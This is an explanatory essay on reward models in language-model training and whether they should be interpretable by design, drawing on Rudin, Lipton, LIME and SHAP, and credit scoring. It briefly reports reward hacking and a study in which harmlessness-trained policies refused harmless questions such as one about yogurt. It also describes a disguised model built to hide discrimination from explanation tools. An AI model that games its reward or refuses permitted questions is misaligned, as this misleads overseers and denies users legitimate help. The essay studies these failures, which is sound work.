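# Should safety-critical reward models be inherently interpretable rather than explained after the fact?

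## What is a reward model, and when is it interpretable?

A reward model gives an AI system's output a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These systems first learn to predict the next word of a text, which is a different skill from answering truthfully or refusing to help with a poisoning, so developers then train them on the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually another neural network with billions of adjustable values, and nobody can follow how it computes a score.

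Well before reward models mattered much, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when the stakes are high, people should build models they can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Her examples were mostly models that make predictions, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Applying her argument to reward models takes some care, because they have a different job from predictive models and "readable" has several meanings.

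### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers written by people. Good examples are expensive and never cover everything users ask, so in the second stage people only have to compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many of these labeled pairs, called preference pairs. Finally, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

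A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, the difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a person would pick A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is about 0.13 here if the person picked A and 2.13 if they picked B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the formula can accommodate noisy or unreliable labellers because it gives a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the scores,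 so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, and a score of 3 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A preference pair records which response a person preferred but not why, so a reward model can fit the label with any feature that separates the two responses. If people tend to pick the more thorough answer, and thorough answers tend to be long, then length will fit the data nearly as well as thoroughness. Miao and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of the method, because the same human feedback is compatible with several interpretations and a reward model can learn a spurious one.

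A reward model's architecture does little to make it interpretable. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a single linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) writes this as r = w·h + b, where r is the score, h is the list of internal values, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nadaf examined, 32 layers produce an h with 4,096 entries. The last step is simple arithmetic, but none of the entries is labelled with a meaning, so a score of 3 might reflect accuracy, politeness and length in any proportion. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer* that comparing two scores shows users which response the model favours, but not which feature of the response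 made the difference.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training loop that uses the finished reward model. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights according to those scores. This loop often repeats for thousands of batches or more. Developers often add a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from the text that people judged.

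### Judges and programmed checks

A score can also come from a source other than preference pairs, such as running the program written to solve a programming problem. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes 2,847 training problems from past Olympiad-level contests. The training system compiles each C++ solution, runs it against tests specific to that problem, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Researchers call such rewards verifiable.

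Medical advice has no such test. Developers can instead write down what a good answer would contain and have a language model, the judge, decide which of these criteria a response meets. The list of criteria with their weights is called a rubric. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the shift from programmed checks to rubrics as an expansion into tasks where style and preference matter as well as correctness, but they note that the approach depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give interpretability as the first motive for using rubrics, since the usual single score leaves it unclear why a response did well or badly.

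Training runs in 2026 combine these sources. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an account of an earlier model in the same series, verifiable rewards make up the primary stage of reinforcement learning, and RLHF comes later to improve instruction-following and the general quality of conversation. The Nemotron 3.5 recipe runs the two together and routes each response to whichever check or reward model fits the task. For chat it uses a generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes its verdict as text, and it takes the mean of separate rubric scores in place of one overall score. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers use rule-based checks and test cases where a task is easy to verify, and have dropped the conventional single-score reward model everywhere else in favour of rubrics and a generative reward model. (The network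 that acts as judge there is the policy itself, which trains at judging and answering together.)

Two developers are a small sample, and single-score models are still in use, partly for a technical reason. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative reward models rank responses much better than single-score models trained on the same preference data, but bring only marginal gains when developers use them to produce scores for reinforcement learning. A generative model produces a comparison that has to be converted into the graded number a single-score model gives directly, and the conversion works poorly. The 2025 textbook reported that generative models were worse at ranking too, so that has changed quickly. Broadly, as of late 2026, programmed checks are used for much of the training in mathematics and code, and judges with rubrics are becoming the main method for open-ended tasks at the developers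 who publish their recipes. Research on explaining reward models still focuses mainly on learned single-score models.

### Senses of "interpretable"

Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. "Interpretable" is harder to define. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and he split the idea into parts that researchers still use.

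The strictest standard of interpretability is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Some rewards meet this standard easily. When NVIDIA trained a model to answer questions about video, a correct answer kept its full reward if the reasoning ran to 1,024 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Beyond that, a multiplier fell in a straight line to 0.95 at 4,096 tokens and stayed there. A person can calculate by hand that a correct answer with 2,560 tokens of reasoning keeps 0.975 of its reward.

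Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and calculation must have a meaning of its own, even if the whole model is too large to hold in mind. A linear model with named inputs qualifies. The last layer of an ordinary reward model does not, because Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful, and this layer's inputs are 4,096 anonymous entries. Lipton also warns that weights on named inputs are easy to misread. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

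Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency matters to someone who has to retrain a model on new data, but it does little to explain how a given response got its score.

Rudin defines interpretability differently. She argues that no single definition fits every field, but that an interpretable model usually has a constrained form. It may have few terms (sparsity), its output may be a sum of separate terms (additivity), or its output may move in only one direction as some input rises (monotonicity). NVIDIA's length rule is monotone because longer reasoning never raises the reward of a correct answer. A large network could satisfy the same constraint and be otherwise unreadable, which is why Rudin describes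 a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

A model's type alone does not determine whether it has any of these properties. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sorted the methods in a large benchmark by Lipton's three senses, placing decision trees under simulatability and linear regression under decomposability. This is a sensible way to organise a benchmark, but no one could work through a decision tree with thousands of branches, and Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a tree.

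### One example, read and explained

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a black box after training, without changing the model. (People's explanations of their own choices are also post-hoc, as Lipton observes, because they aren't read directly from the brain.) An invented example shows how this differs from reading a model. A user writes that her father has chest pain and a numb left arm, and asks what to do. Response A tells her to call an ambulance at once and explains why these symptoms are urgent. Response B explains the symptoms just as well, but suggests waiting an hour to see whether they pass.

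Suppose the reward comes from a rubric with three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +5 | met | not met |
| Explains why the symptoms are urgent | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests waiting | −4 | not met | met |

Plesner and colleagues calculate the reward by adding the weights of the criteria that a response meets and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. Response A gets 8/8, or 1. Response B gets (3 − 4)/8, or −0.125. The table accounts for the whole gap and can also be used to score untested responses. If B added the advice to call an ambulance while still suggesting a wait, it would score 0.5. The table doesn't show how the judge decided that a criterion was met. The judge is a neural network, so its verdicts are opaque and the reward model is only partly interpretable, even though its formula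 is readable.

Suppose the reward comes from an ordinary single-score model, which gives A a 3 and B a 1. To explain the gap, He and colleagues would have a language model propose a behaviour that might account for it, such as "urges immediate emergency care". They would then rewrite B to include the behaviour, rewrite A to leave it out, and score both again. If B's score rises and A's falls, that supports the proposal. This is real evidence because it comes from changing the responses and observing the effect on the score. But the rewritten B may also be longer or more confident in tone, and either could have changed its score. Testing each alternative explanation requires another rewrite, and there is no limit to the possible alternatives. Unlike the rubric's formula, which is the computation itself, an explanation of this kind may not match what the model computes, so someone has to measure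 its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches.

### A prediction and a target

A reward model predicts which response a person would prefer, and developers can test it on preference pairs held back from training. They then train a policy to maximise the model's output, so the policy's responses change in whatever direction raises that output. The 2023 survey of RLHF notes that a reward model fitted to comparisons may predict them well and still produce a poor policy.

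Credit scores can be gamed too. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits or opening new accounts, neither of which makes them any better at repaying. The difference between the two cases is one of degree, but it is very large. A borrower has a few such moves and makes them slowly. The main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super ran for 120 updates with a batch of 8,192 responses each, or nearly a million scored attempts, and an optimiser adjusted the policy after every batch. Any kind of response that scores higher than it should has a good chance of turning up in that many attempts, and training then makes it more common. This is how reward hacking arises, where the policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

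It also changes what a reader has to look for. Someone checking a credit model mainly wants to know whether it treats ordinary applicants sensibly, while someone checking a reward model has to think about responses that nobody has written yet. In the chest-pain rubric, a reply could recommend an ambulance, explain the symptoms, add an invented drug dose and still score a perfect 1, since no criterion covers doses. A careful reader can find that gap in three lines of text. The single-score model may have the same gap, but a reader would have to think of it first and then test for it.

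Nadaf calls the reward model the most safety-critical component of the alignment pipeline, arguing that a policy inherits its wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". "Exactly" is too strong, given the KL penalties and mixture of rewards in a modern training run, but the inheritance is easy to observe. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that were trained mostly for harmlessness and came to refuse harmless questions, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model had been giving those refusals high scores. The researchers discovered the fault when they scored the same responses with a second reward model, which had not been used in training and penalized the refusals.

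A reward model is safety-critical when a fault in its scores could train a policy into seriously harmful behaviour that later checks would probably miss. Such behaviour could involve advice on drug doses, help with weapons, or dishonesty about what an AI agent has done on someone's computer. A fault that makes a policy refuse to discuss yogurt is only a nuisance. Reward models that score medical answers often meet this definition, while those that score contest programs rarely do. Faults in a safety-critical reward model are harder to correct than faults in a lender's credit scores because of when they take effect. A bad credit score harms applicants one by one, and each can at least ask for the reasons. A reward model has usually shaped the policy before anyone uses it, and every copy of the policy carries the result, so the fault needs to be found before or during training.

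## What is the case against explaining black boxes after the fact?

A developer looking for faults in a reward model can either explain an opaque model after the fact or build an interpretable one. Rudin raises five objections to explaining opaque models, and some apply to reward models better than others.

### Rudin's five objections

People usually defend black boxes on the ground that they predict better. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. On data like these, she argues, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks, and tuning one algorithm can matter more than swapping it for another. Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed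 dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read a model, noticed that something in the data was wrong and fixed it. (The records included cable accounts from the 1890s, so there was plenty to fix.)

One project isn't enough to establish a general rule, and Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw inputs such as images and speech. She thinks a network can be partly interpretable even there. She and her colleagues built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the throat of a known sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network they started from. But a reward model takes in raw text, which is much closer to pixels than to a table of missed payments, so her evidence on structured data is weak evidence about reward models.

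Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be a simpler model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation used alongside a black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A rule based on race could reproduce many of its predictions, but would be a false account of a model that never used race. Rudin would rather call such explanations summaries of predictions.

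An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps locate the important pixels without showing how the network used them. Similarly, if a method highlights a sentence that advises calling an ambulance, it doesn't show whether the reward model rewarded the advice or only its confident tone.

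Rudin's other two objections concern the people who work with a score. The first is that they will find it hard to combine a black box's output with facts it didn't take into account. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to adjust for that themselves without knowing by how much. The second is that complicated procedures lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. A published formula with 130 inputs would lead to just as many typing errors, so this is an objection to long forms. It also doesn't apply to reward models, because nobody types in their inputs. But Rudin adds that anyone who explains a faulty black box has two models to debug, and that problem does apply to reward models.

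### From 90% agreement to distrust

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so "one cannot trust the explanations, and thus one cannot trust the original black box". The 90% figure is generous, since *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a test in which the best method for ranking the importance of features only approached 85% agreement.

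The argument is too harsh in one respect. Agreement here means giving the same prediction, so anyone who can run both models can check the case at hand and discard the explanation if the predictions differ, as they do 10% of the time. The 90% of cases where the predictions match are more worrying, because the explanation's reasons may still differ from the model's, as in the example of race and criminal history.

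An explanation can also agree with a black box in most cases and still be nearly useless. If a lender's black box approves 90% of applicants, the explanation "it approves everyone" matches 90% of its decisions but accounts for none of the refusals.

The last step in Rudin's argument, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, doesn't follow. Long testing may already have given us reason to trust the model. A poor explanation adds no further reason, but it doesn't invalidate the tests.

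"Must be wrong" is also too strong for explanations of single decisions. Rudin's own appendix describes a lending model with many rules, perhaps hundreds, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. If a lender shows a rejected applicant the rule she triggered, the explanation is exactly true even though it omits nearly all of the model. The lender can be sure it is true because the rule is part of the model. A post-hoc method might also give a true explanation in a particular case, but its user would have trouble knowing that it had.

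For a reward model, where an explanation fails matters more than how often it fails overall. Developers would naturally measure fidelity on ordinary responses, but an explanation with 99% fidelity there could be wrong about most of the responses the policy ends up producing.

### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin also expects accurate interpretable models to exist in fields where nobody has looked for them. Her reason comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same dataset with nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime.

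Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea exact. Take a class of models F and a small margin θ. If L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

If the best model misclassifies 27% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 28%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F in that set.

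Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They first illustrate this with an example in which F has 100,000 models, 1% of them are good, and the simple models are a random sample of F. With 526 simple models, there is at least a 99% chance that one of them is good. If only 0.1% of F is good, it takes 5,156. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. In practice, the simple models might be clustered in one part of F, far from the good ones.

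Their main theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance δ of it, and the loss must be smooth, so that a small change in a model changes its error only slightly. Suppose we pack the Rashomon set with as many separate balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball contains at least one simple model, because its center has a simple neighbor within δ. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls, and a larger Rashomon set usually has room for more balls.

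If the Rashomon set is small, the theorem guarantees nothing. Semenova and colleagues also say that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice, but that a dataset's Rashomon set may well be large if several standard algorithms perform about equally well on it, which is easy to check. "Simple" in the theorem refers to mathematical complexity, so a person may not be able to read a model that is simple in that sense.

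Nor does the theorem say how to find the simple model. Rudin's usual method is to search for the model that minimizes

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the accuracy she would give up to make the model one term shorter. With λ at 0.01, a term has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This is a hard computational problem, and for some kinds of model exact solutions became practical only in the last decade or so.

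Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, later restated the argument mainly for tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as the data used in bail, lending and healthcare. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noise matters. When outcomes are partly random, complex models tend to fit the randomness. Analysts who notice this switch to simpler classes of models, where a larger share of the models is good. On 19 datasets, this share, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as trees and linear models became more complex.

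Preference data fit only half of this description. The labels are noisy, since people often disagree about which response is better, but the inputs have no named columns. A short decision tree over individual words is unlikely to be nearly as accurate as a network that can process a whole argument, so the theorem's first condition probably fails unless someone first turns the text into meaningful features. Even a readable model from the Rashomon set matches the others only on average, and Rudin and colleagues stress that equally good models can differ dramatically on individual cases. Two reward models with the same accuracy on preference pairs could therefore reward quite different things in the unusual responses that training steers toward.

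### How LIME and SHAP work

Most of the evidence against post-hoc explanation concerns LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

To explain a decision on a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the black box on each and fits a small linear model to the results. It looks for the linear model g that minimizes

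Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x′ is an altered copy of the input, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) counts the features that g uses. The weights in g are the explanation.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Suppose a model's average output is 0.3. Filling in only an applicant's income raises it to 0.5, filling in only her debts raises it to 0.4, and filling in both raises it to 0.8. Income adds 0.2 if it is filled in first and 0.4 if it is filled in second, so its credit is the average, 0.3. Debts add 0.1 if filled in first and 0.3 if second, so their credit is 0.2. The credits sum to 0.5, the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so SHAP usually samples them, and it fills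 in missing features with typical values from the data.

### Fooling the methods

The altered copies that both methods rely on are often unrealistic. One might describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest company could train a detector to recognize such copies. Their disguised model applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to those that look altered.

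They built disguised models for three datasets. The discriminatory rule used only sex for the loan dataset and only race for the other two, while the harmless rule used a single decoy feature. The table shows how often the attack kept race or sex from ranking first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

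| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the discriminatory rule every time, so concealing the discrimination did not reduce it. Fooling SHAP required models that discriminated somewhat less. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoy features, with success rates of 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP's credits must add up to the full gap between the model's output and its average output, so they are spread over several features when no single feature explains the output.

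This experiment depends on deliberate deception, and a developer has little reason to deceive itself about its own reward model. But even without deception, LIME and SHAP rely on a black box's outputs for strange inputs, which may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary inputs. Researchers have kept working on defenses against the attack, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

### Explanations that disagree

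Post-hoc explanation methods can conflict even when nobody is attacking them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

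The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods on models trained on four datasets. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. On a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the eleven most important words. On images, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, applied to single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

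Conflicting explanations can all be true. Consider a readable score, 2*a* + *b*, in a case where *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, and the population averages are 0 for *a* and 5 for *b*. The plain gradient rates *a* as more important than *b*, by 2 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as another of the six methods does, rates *b* as more important than *a*, by 5 to 2. SHAP measures from the average, so it attributes 2 to *a* and 0 to *b*. Each result is a correct answer to a different question, which may be why Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even over logistic regression, a model people can read directly.

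In practice, users seldom know which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settled disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on a favorite method or a rule of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, comes from these 14 people.

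*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) instead compared SHAP explanations across several equally good models on each of five datasets. The explanations varied widely when the models were trained on fewer than 128 examples and converged as the number of examples increased. This is somewhat encouraging because preference datasets are much larger, but the five datasets were tables with at most 30 named features, and it isn't obvious that the result extends to text.

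### In defense of black boxes

Some philosophers think Rudin asks too much of an explanation. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that LIME's linear model works differently from the black box and sometimes makes different predictions, but denies that this makes it useless. Scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that misrepresent the world on purpose. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. A simplified model of a neural network could also be informative despite being false.

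Sullivan agrees that being false doesn't by itself make an explanation bad, but argues that the leading methods often fail as idealizations. The ideal gas law works because interactions between particles hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists know to use other equations at high pressure. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometers while those from farms traveled much further, which overstated the farms' share of the pollution. A good idealization of this kind distorts only what makes no difference to the result. This is a better test than Rudin's demand for perfect fidelity, though still a strict one. LIME fails it badly in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, where the explanation omitted race, the one feature that decided the real cases.

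Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, suggest looking for the mechanisms inside the network. Such an account can also be wrong, but it aims to describe the black box's own computation, so Rudin's objection that an explanation computes something different from the black box is weaker against it.

A more radical reply is that interpretability is the wrong goal. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. It also argues that people have mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and should instead discuss what they wanted interpretability for. The complaint about meaning is only partly fair, since one kind of interpretability, Lipton's simulatability, is precise enough to test. But the advice is sound. Making a reward model readable is worth the trade-offs only if it helps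 people find faults in time.

Sullivan lists several authors who consider explanation methods unnecessary and would put the effort into testing models for reliability instead. Aspirin is a good precedent for this view, since doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote weighs this view against explanation and interpretable design in healthcare, and holds that opacity matters insofar as it threatens a model's ability to work on new cases or clinicians' ability to make good decisions when using it.

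Testing is weakest on new cases. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the equipment used and nothing about the patient's lungs. A test on more images from the same hospitals could easily have missed this, though Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed it. The problem is worse for reward models because the policy keeps changing. Developers can keep testing as it changes, and an interpretable model needs testing too, but a test can only cover responses that already exist.

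Companies also defend black boxes by arguing that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to raise without real improvement, so publishing it should do good. That is optimistic for a reward model, which only approximates what people want. But secrecy wouldn't protect it either, because an optimizer finds the model's errors by trial, without reading the formula.

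### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin complains that European data-protection law requires explanations without making clear whether they have to be accurate or complete. Her stronger proposal would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Because companies earn little from a formula that anyone can copy, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She accepts that applying such a rule too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

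The weaker proposal would let organizations deploy black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. They would therefore have to try interpretable methods, and Rudin expects them to try properly because a half-hearted attempt would be open to public criticism.

The ban is hard to apply to reward models because a regulator would have to decide what counts as equal performance. Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, so a regulator who compared only accuracy might ban the wrong model. The reporting rule is easier to adapt. A developer would publish the accuracy on held-out pairs and the quality of the trained policy for both the readable model and the opaque one.

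## What does lending show?

Credit scoring suits Rudin's argument well. The inputs are named columns, the outcomes are noisy, and the law in many countries requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Her own group also tested the argument on credit scoring in a public contest.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces America's main consumer credit score, released data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for home equity lines of credit. Each application had 23 features from credit-bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. FICO asked entrants to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, far more than in ordinary lending. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) described the entry from Rudin's group at Duke in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent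 Explanations for Credit Risk*. They reported that FICO also asked for explanations of the whole model and of single predictions, and wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features rose.

IBM's team won, and Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI Explainability 360* how FICO judged the entries. FICO showed each model's explanations, without its predictions, to data scientists who knew the field, and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of an entry's score and their speed for 30%. This comes close to testing Lipton's simulatability, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts borrowers' behaviour. A model that refused everyone would have scored well on this test, though FICO also asked contestants for accurate models.

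IBM's model consisted of two rules with three conditions each. Anyone who met all the conditions of either rule got one prediction, and everyone else got the other. It was right about 72% of the time, while the best models of any kind reached about 74%.

### How Duke's model adds up risk

The Duke entry, which won a separate award, is longer than two rules but still readable. It gives an applicant points for the interval in which each feature falls. One feature, the external risk estimate, rolls several markers of risk into a single number, and a higher number means a safer borrower:

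| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The points can only fall as the estimate rises, because training may add risk for each threshold that an applicant falls below but may never subtract it. The developers sorted the 23 features into ten groups of related features, called subscales. Each subscale adds up its points and a constant, then converts the total into a probability of default based on those features alone. In the developers' example, the external risk estimate by itself implies a risk of 81.9%. A second layer combines the ten probabilities:

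r = σ(b + α1r1 + α2r2 + … + α10r10)

Here r is the final probability of default, r1 to r10 are the subscale probabilities, b is a constant, and the weights α cannot be negative. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) also turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model.

The reasons for a refusal come directly from the model's arithmetic. One demonstration applicant has a predicted risk of 95.2%, with late payments contributing 1.973 to the sum and a short credit history 1.947. The model's four listed reasons are a bad delinquency in the past year, too many accounts with late payments, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons. Even a readable model's reasons need some editing before they are sent out. The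 model is also not fully readable, since its formula takes the external risk estimate as given, much as a rubric takes the judge's verdicts.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the model with black boxes on the FICO data. The table includes AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. XGBoost is a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

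| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost, using Duke's intervals | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, using Duke's intervals | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, using Duke's intervals | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, using the original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| IBM's rule method | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The top four models are too close to rank, because each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test samples. XGBoost's improvement with predefined intervals is odd, since its trees choose their own cut-off points. Without them, it may have been fitting noise in a small dataset, and more careful tuning might have helped. But IBM's team also put the best accuracy at around 74%, so Duke's model was probably close to the highest accuracy the data allows.

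The Duke team's criticism of post-hoc explanations is less convincing. They object that a lender might cite "too many accounts open" to one applicant while approving another with just as many. This happens with any additive model, including theirs, because the second applicant may make up the points on other factors. They propose giving applicants a rule that holds for every past case. One such rule covers 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and heavy use of their credit lines, all of whom the model rated as high risk. The rule is a useful summary, but the method that finds it needs only a model's predictions, so a lender could use it on a black box too.

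### Do two percentage points matter?

Two percentage points of accuracy amount to 200 extra mistakes in 10,000 applications. Suppose a lender loses $1,000 in profit by refusing someone who would have repaid, and $10,000 by lending to someone who defaults. The extra mistakes would then cost between $200,000 and $2 million, depending on how many were of each kind. Duke's result suggests that a lender could avoid this cost, because on this dataset the two points were lost by limiting the model to six conditions, and a somewhat longer readable model regained them.

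Lenders also need more than a yes or no. They set their own cut-off for approval and may charge riskier borrowers more, so they need a model that ranks applicants, which two rules do only crudely. (The AUC of 0.621 probably exaggerates the problem. When half the borrowers default, a yes-or-no model that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71.)

### Larger datasets

The FICO data may have been too small, and its features too well prepared, for complex models to show an advantage. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study run by the nonprofit FinRegLab with Stanford researchers, used a much larger dataset. Its models predicted serious default within two years from the credit-bureau records of about 650,000 credit card applicants. Logistic regression on 44 features had an AUC of 0.82, and XGBoost on all 652 features reached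 0.87. This is a real gain, since XGBoost ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as less risky than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 13% of the time instead of 18%.

It is less clear how much of that gain came from complexity, because XGBoost also had fifteen times as many features. On the same 44 features, a small neural network did worse than logistic regression, at 0.80. Technology companies contributed six more models, including one with only 20 features designed for transparency and another that combined four linear models. The study does not disclose which model got which score, but only one of the six scored below 0.863, so at least one of those two simpler designs came within a point of XGBoost. The study also hid the names of some features from the companies, so they could make less use of expert knowledge. That probably hurt readable models most, since they depend on people choosing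 good features.

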